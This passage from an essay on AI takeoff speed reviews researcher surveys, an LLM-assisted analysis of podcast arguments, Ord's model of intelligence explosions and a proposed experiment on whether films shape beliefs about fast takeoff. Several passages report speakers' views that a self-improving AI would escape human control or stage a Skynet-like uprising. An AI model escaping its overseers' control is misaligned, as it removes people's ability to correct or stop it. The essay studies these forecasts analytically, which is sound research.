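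Going by the medians, about half of the probability falls between 2 and 30 years, which fits a takeoff lasting years better than one lasting days. This estimate is rough, because the median respondent to one question may not be the median respondent to another.

Answers to another question give a possible reason to doubt a very quick feedback loop. Respondents considered how AI progress would have changed if the past decade had seen only half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less researcher effort or weaker progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. An AI that automates researchers adds researcher effort directly but adds chips only slowly, so anyone who shares this view should expect automation to help less. Grace and colleagues warn that a surprising number of people answered 0 or 100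 percent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

### What the unchanged answers can show

Researchers changed their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, but their median answers about takeoff speed didn't move. In 2016 and 2022, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047. GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety also came out that year. If excitement or public alarm easily pushed researchers towards expecting a faster takeoff, the 2023 survey would probably have shown it.

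This is weak evidence that films did not influence the answers, because a constant influence would produce constant answers. Someone who saw *Terminator 2* as a teenager in 1991, for example, had seen it before all three surveys. The result is evidence only against an influence that grew or shrank between 2016 and 2023.

The survey result also does little to show that researchers ignore evidence. Until 2023, AI progress mostly showed how quickly systems improve while they are still worse than people at many things. The survey question was about what happens after machines surpass people at everything, so a researcher could reasonably think GPT-4 had little bearing on it.

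The median can also stay the same while opinions change. The answer "41–60%" covers twenty points, so the typical estimate could have risen from 42 to 58 percent without changing the result. Some people could also have moved up while others moved down. AI Impacts did not follow one group of people through all three surveys. It drew on two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, although Grace and colleagues found that the change in venues made no notable difference to opinions. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part.

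A bigger worry is how much the answers depend on wording. When the survey fixed the probability and asked for a year, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. When it fixed the years and asked for probabilities, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked.

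If wording matters this much, many people are probably forming an estimate while they answer. A vivid story they had just read might influence their estimates in the same way. The stable medians don't prove that researchers had thought hard about takeoff, because a rough impression can also stay the same for years if nothing challenges it.

The survey question closest to the film-plot objection asked how much of people's concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstanding AI research. About 55 percent of respondents said almost entirely or to a large extent. They may have been thinking of films, but they could equally have been thinking of newspaper articles or arguments by people outside the field.

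In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. That survey can't show how researchers have reacted to anything since 2023.

### The reasons that podcast guests give

*Why They Disagree*, by three business school researchers, examines the reasons people give for their views on AI. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects and dangers of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises supporting them. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their results and wrote the final version.

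The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and value judgments, and added premises that speakers had left unstated. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanently guaranteeing safe AI would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

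Of the 1,943 conclusions in the collection, 209 concerned AI as a threat to human existence. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and found that the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On average, about 40 percent of these were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts and 11 percent about values.

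Takeoff speed was the underlying issue in one of the disputes they describe in detail. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, with engineers adding safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expected AI to keep improving and eventually modify itself, and thought there would be no second chance. The models' analysis listed seven disagreements between them. Four would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

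The researchers also grouped each side's arguments by the cause they rely on. Among arguments about how quickly AI could become decisive, the most common optimistic one was that progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to superintelligence. Ten speakers made it, the earliest in 2018. Others pointed to the years needed to build enough computing equipment. One speaker argued that improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere, and that science uses exponentially more resources to produce steady results.

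On the pessimistic side, ten speakers said that technology is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and another ten said that a self-improving AI would escape control. Nine said that progress is faster than work on safety. None of the 13 types of argument in this group, on either side, refers to fiction.

Fiction appears in other groups. Besides the two optimists who blamed fiction and culture for people's fear of AI, four pessimists described an uprising that the models summarised as following the pattern of Skynet or Frankenstein. These six arguments are among more than 200 about extinction, and the researchers filed none of the six under speed.

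The method would probably miss many uses of the film-plot objection. The summaries leave out digressions, and a quick joke about *The Terminator* could easily count as one. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from the summaries, so they couldn't have noticed a remark the summaries left out. The researchers make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. They note that the reasons people give for a view may not be what led them to it, so a guest might have gotten a view from films without knowing it.

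Events may have influenced how worried people were more than how fast they thought takeoff would be. The odds that a guest on Fridman's podcast reached a pessimistic conclusion were about one and a half times as high after ChatGPT's release as before. But the average probability that AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. Different people answered each survey, and Fridman chose his guests, so neither change shows that any individual changed their mind.

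### How quickly AI could improve AI

None of this settles how fast a takeoff could be. Ability might grow according to a rule that economists often use:

rate of change in ability = *k* × (ability)^*r*

Here *k* is a constant and *r* is how strongly existing ability speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is more than 1, ability becomes infinite on a particular date, as in the model that Thorstad criticised.

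Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field expects this literally, because something would stop the growth first. He also objects that the rule treats improvement as continuous, when in practice a better AI can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time for one round the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, ability can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds.

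Suppose, as an invented example, that each round of improvement takes six months and adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6 after six months, 42 after a year and 1,806 after 18 months, and it passes 3 million after two years. It grows very fast but never becomes infinite. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would become infinite after three months, before the first improved system was ready. A modeller who leaves out waiting time can therefore make a takeoff look faster, much as a novelist can by leaving out failed experiments.

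Ability can become infinite only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Ord describes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who in 1985 imagined AI doing the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the faster machines finish the next in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers would be 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five, and would go on doubling in speed every three months.

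Ord concludes that if the feedback is strong enough, people should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. Takeoff could still be very short. But if each round of feedback takes a month, a week-long takeoff has to fit inside a single round, so one new system would have to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which would be a discontinuity. Without a discontinuity, a takeoff lasting days needs rounds that take hours.

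Whether rounds could be that short depends on what the AI is improving. Ord says many of these feedback loops take months or years. His examples include AI that designs better chips, makes training more efficient, adjusts its own internal settings or rewrites the software around it. New chips have to be made in factories, while a software change might take an afternoon. So the case for fast takeoff depends on how much an AI could gain from quick software changes before it needed more chips or a long training run.

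Experiments may also take just as long with greater intelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing ideas. In the simulation, more intelligent agents choose better ideas, but each test takes the same amount of time.

If one in ten of the available ideas is useful, a perfect agent, which always chooses a useful one, is about five times as fast as an agent that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses at random. If one in a hundred is useful, the perfect agent is about nine times as fast, and it can never be more than ten times as fast. In the simulation, perfect agents finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

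This limit follows from the simulation's assumption that no agent can think of a quicker test. An AI that could replace a laboratory experiment with a good calculation would not face it. Luuk also accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work, which includes a lot of AI research. The argument is therefore stronger against an AI inventing new biology in a week than against one becoming a much better programmer in that time.

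### Which expectations the record fits

AI was helping to improve AI long before anyone claimed it was superintelligent. Ord's examples include a better method for training neural networks in 2016, a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022 and, by 2026, AI that writes code for new systems and runs experiments to improve them. These examples fit Christiano's argument that AI should be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and they count against any scenario in which self-improvement begins only when a machine reaches human level.

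The record counts much less against Yudkowsky, who allowed that a long, smooth build-up could end abruptly, as in his example of the first nuclear reactor. It also can't yet settle Christiano's own test, because the world economy has come nowhere near doubling in four years.

In the 2023 survey, most researchers said that progress in their area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. Both sides can accept this, since a gradual takeoff also involves acceleration.

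A measure of how much AI already speeds up AI research would be more useful. Sarma and colleagues call this speedup the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They think the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it, but each may be reluctant to publish because of competitors and regulators. Outside estimates based on indirect signs would be far less reliable.

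Outsiders have to rely on self-reported figures, such as Anthropic's for the share of its code that AI writes. Anthropic also sells the AI in question. The figure doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day research project and AI saves four-fifths of that time, the project still takes 68 days, so research goes a little less than one and a half times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to check the AI's code.

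Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people abandon the assumption that advanced AI is a long way off: AI that completes multi-week software projects without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both concern when takeoff might start more than how long it would last, since a laboratory could pass the halfway point and then take ten years to automate the rest.

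*AI 2027* should eventually be easier to check than most forecasts because its events have dates. As of October 2026, the important ones are still ahead, from AI overtaking the best programmers in March 2027 to superintelligence about nine months later. Anyone grading it now can check only the earlier events, which could be much the same in a gradual scenario.

Once the scenario's dates arrive, readers will need to judge its timing and pace separately. If AI overtook the best programmers in March 2029 and became superintelligent that December, *AI 2027* would have predicted both events two years too early but been right about the time between them. If AI overtook the programmers on schedule but took five more years to become superintelligent, the scenario would be right about the start and badly wrong about the pace.

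So far, the record fits the prediction that AI would become increasingly useful for years before anything decisive happened. It doesn't show how quickly the last stage would go, which is the two sides' main disagreement.

### Why a correct forecast doesn't explain a belief

If two people expect takeoff to last less than a year and it lasts nine months, their forecasts were equally accurate, even if one has studied trends in computing and the other has only a vivid memory of *Colossus*.

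Someone who relies on films would presumably do worse over hundreds of forecasts. But takeoff would probably happen only once, and Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts that could show whose probabilities to trust. A single outcome is limited evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one person gives a takeoff within two years a 50 percent chance, and another gives it 10 percent. If it happens, the evidence favours the first person by five to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.8 to one, because they gave that outcome 90 percent and the first gave it 50.

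Neither result would show where the two got their probabilities. Likewise, a slow takeoff wouldn't prove that films had misled the people who expected a fast one, since they might have reasoned well from the evidence and still been wrong. To find out whether a story changed a belief, researchers would have to vary the story and measure whether the belief changes.

### A study that could isolate the effect

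Researchers could write one scenario in four versions, two in which takeoff lasts three days and two in which it lasts four years. At each speed, one version would read like a thriller and the other like an economic report. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, except for a comparison group, which would read something unrelated.

All four versions should be the same length and have the same ending, because a deadly ending might frighten people at any speed. The reports should also contain as many specific details as the thrillers, since a difference between them might otherwise come from detail alone.

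Before and after reading, participants would divide 100 points among takeoffs lasting days or less, weeks or months, years, or decades, and no takeoff at all. The fixed total would stop them from raising every probability at once, which the experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises did. The researchers would measure how many points each person added to the takeoff speed in the version they read.

| If this is true | Three days, thriller | Three days, report | Four years, thriller | Four years, report |
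|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting stories make events seem likelier | Large rise | Small rise | Large rise | Small rise |
| Looking like a film plot makes fast takeoff seem absurd | No rise, or a fall | Small rise | Small rise | Small rise |
| A sober tone earns trust | Small rise | Large rise | Small rise | Large rise |
| Style makes no difference | Small rise | Small rise | Small rise | Small rise |

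The study needs both the three-day and the four-year versions. If it used only the three-day versions and the report persuaded people more than the thriller, the reason could be either that the thriller reminded them of a film or that they trust reports in general. Only general trust in reports would also make the report more persuasive in the four-year versions.

The study would have to be large. If changes in people's answers typically vary by about 20 points, then by a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need roughly 500 people for each version to detect a 5-point difference between the effect of style at one speed and its effect at the other. That makes about 2,000 people before adding the comparison group. Field's experiment was far smaller. Members of the public would be easy to recruit, but a study of AI researchers would need almost as many participants as the whole 2023 survey.

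Researchers should ask last whether the scenario reminded people of a film and how many films about AI they have seen, since asking earlier would make everyone think of films. They should also repeat the takeoff question a month later, because a change that disappears overnight would matter much less than one that lasts.

Reading one short text can't reproduce decades of watching films, and people who already know the *Terminator* plot may learn little from another version of it. A survey of cinema audiences for a popular AI film, like the one in Norwich for *The Day After Tomorrow*, would come closer to measuring the effect of films. It could ask viewers about takeoff speed and compare their answers with those of people who wanted to see the film but had not yet had the chance.
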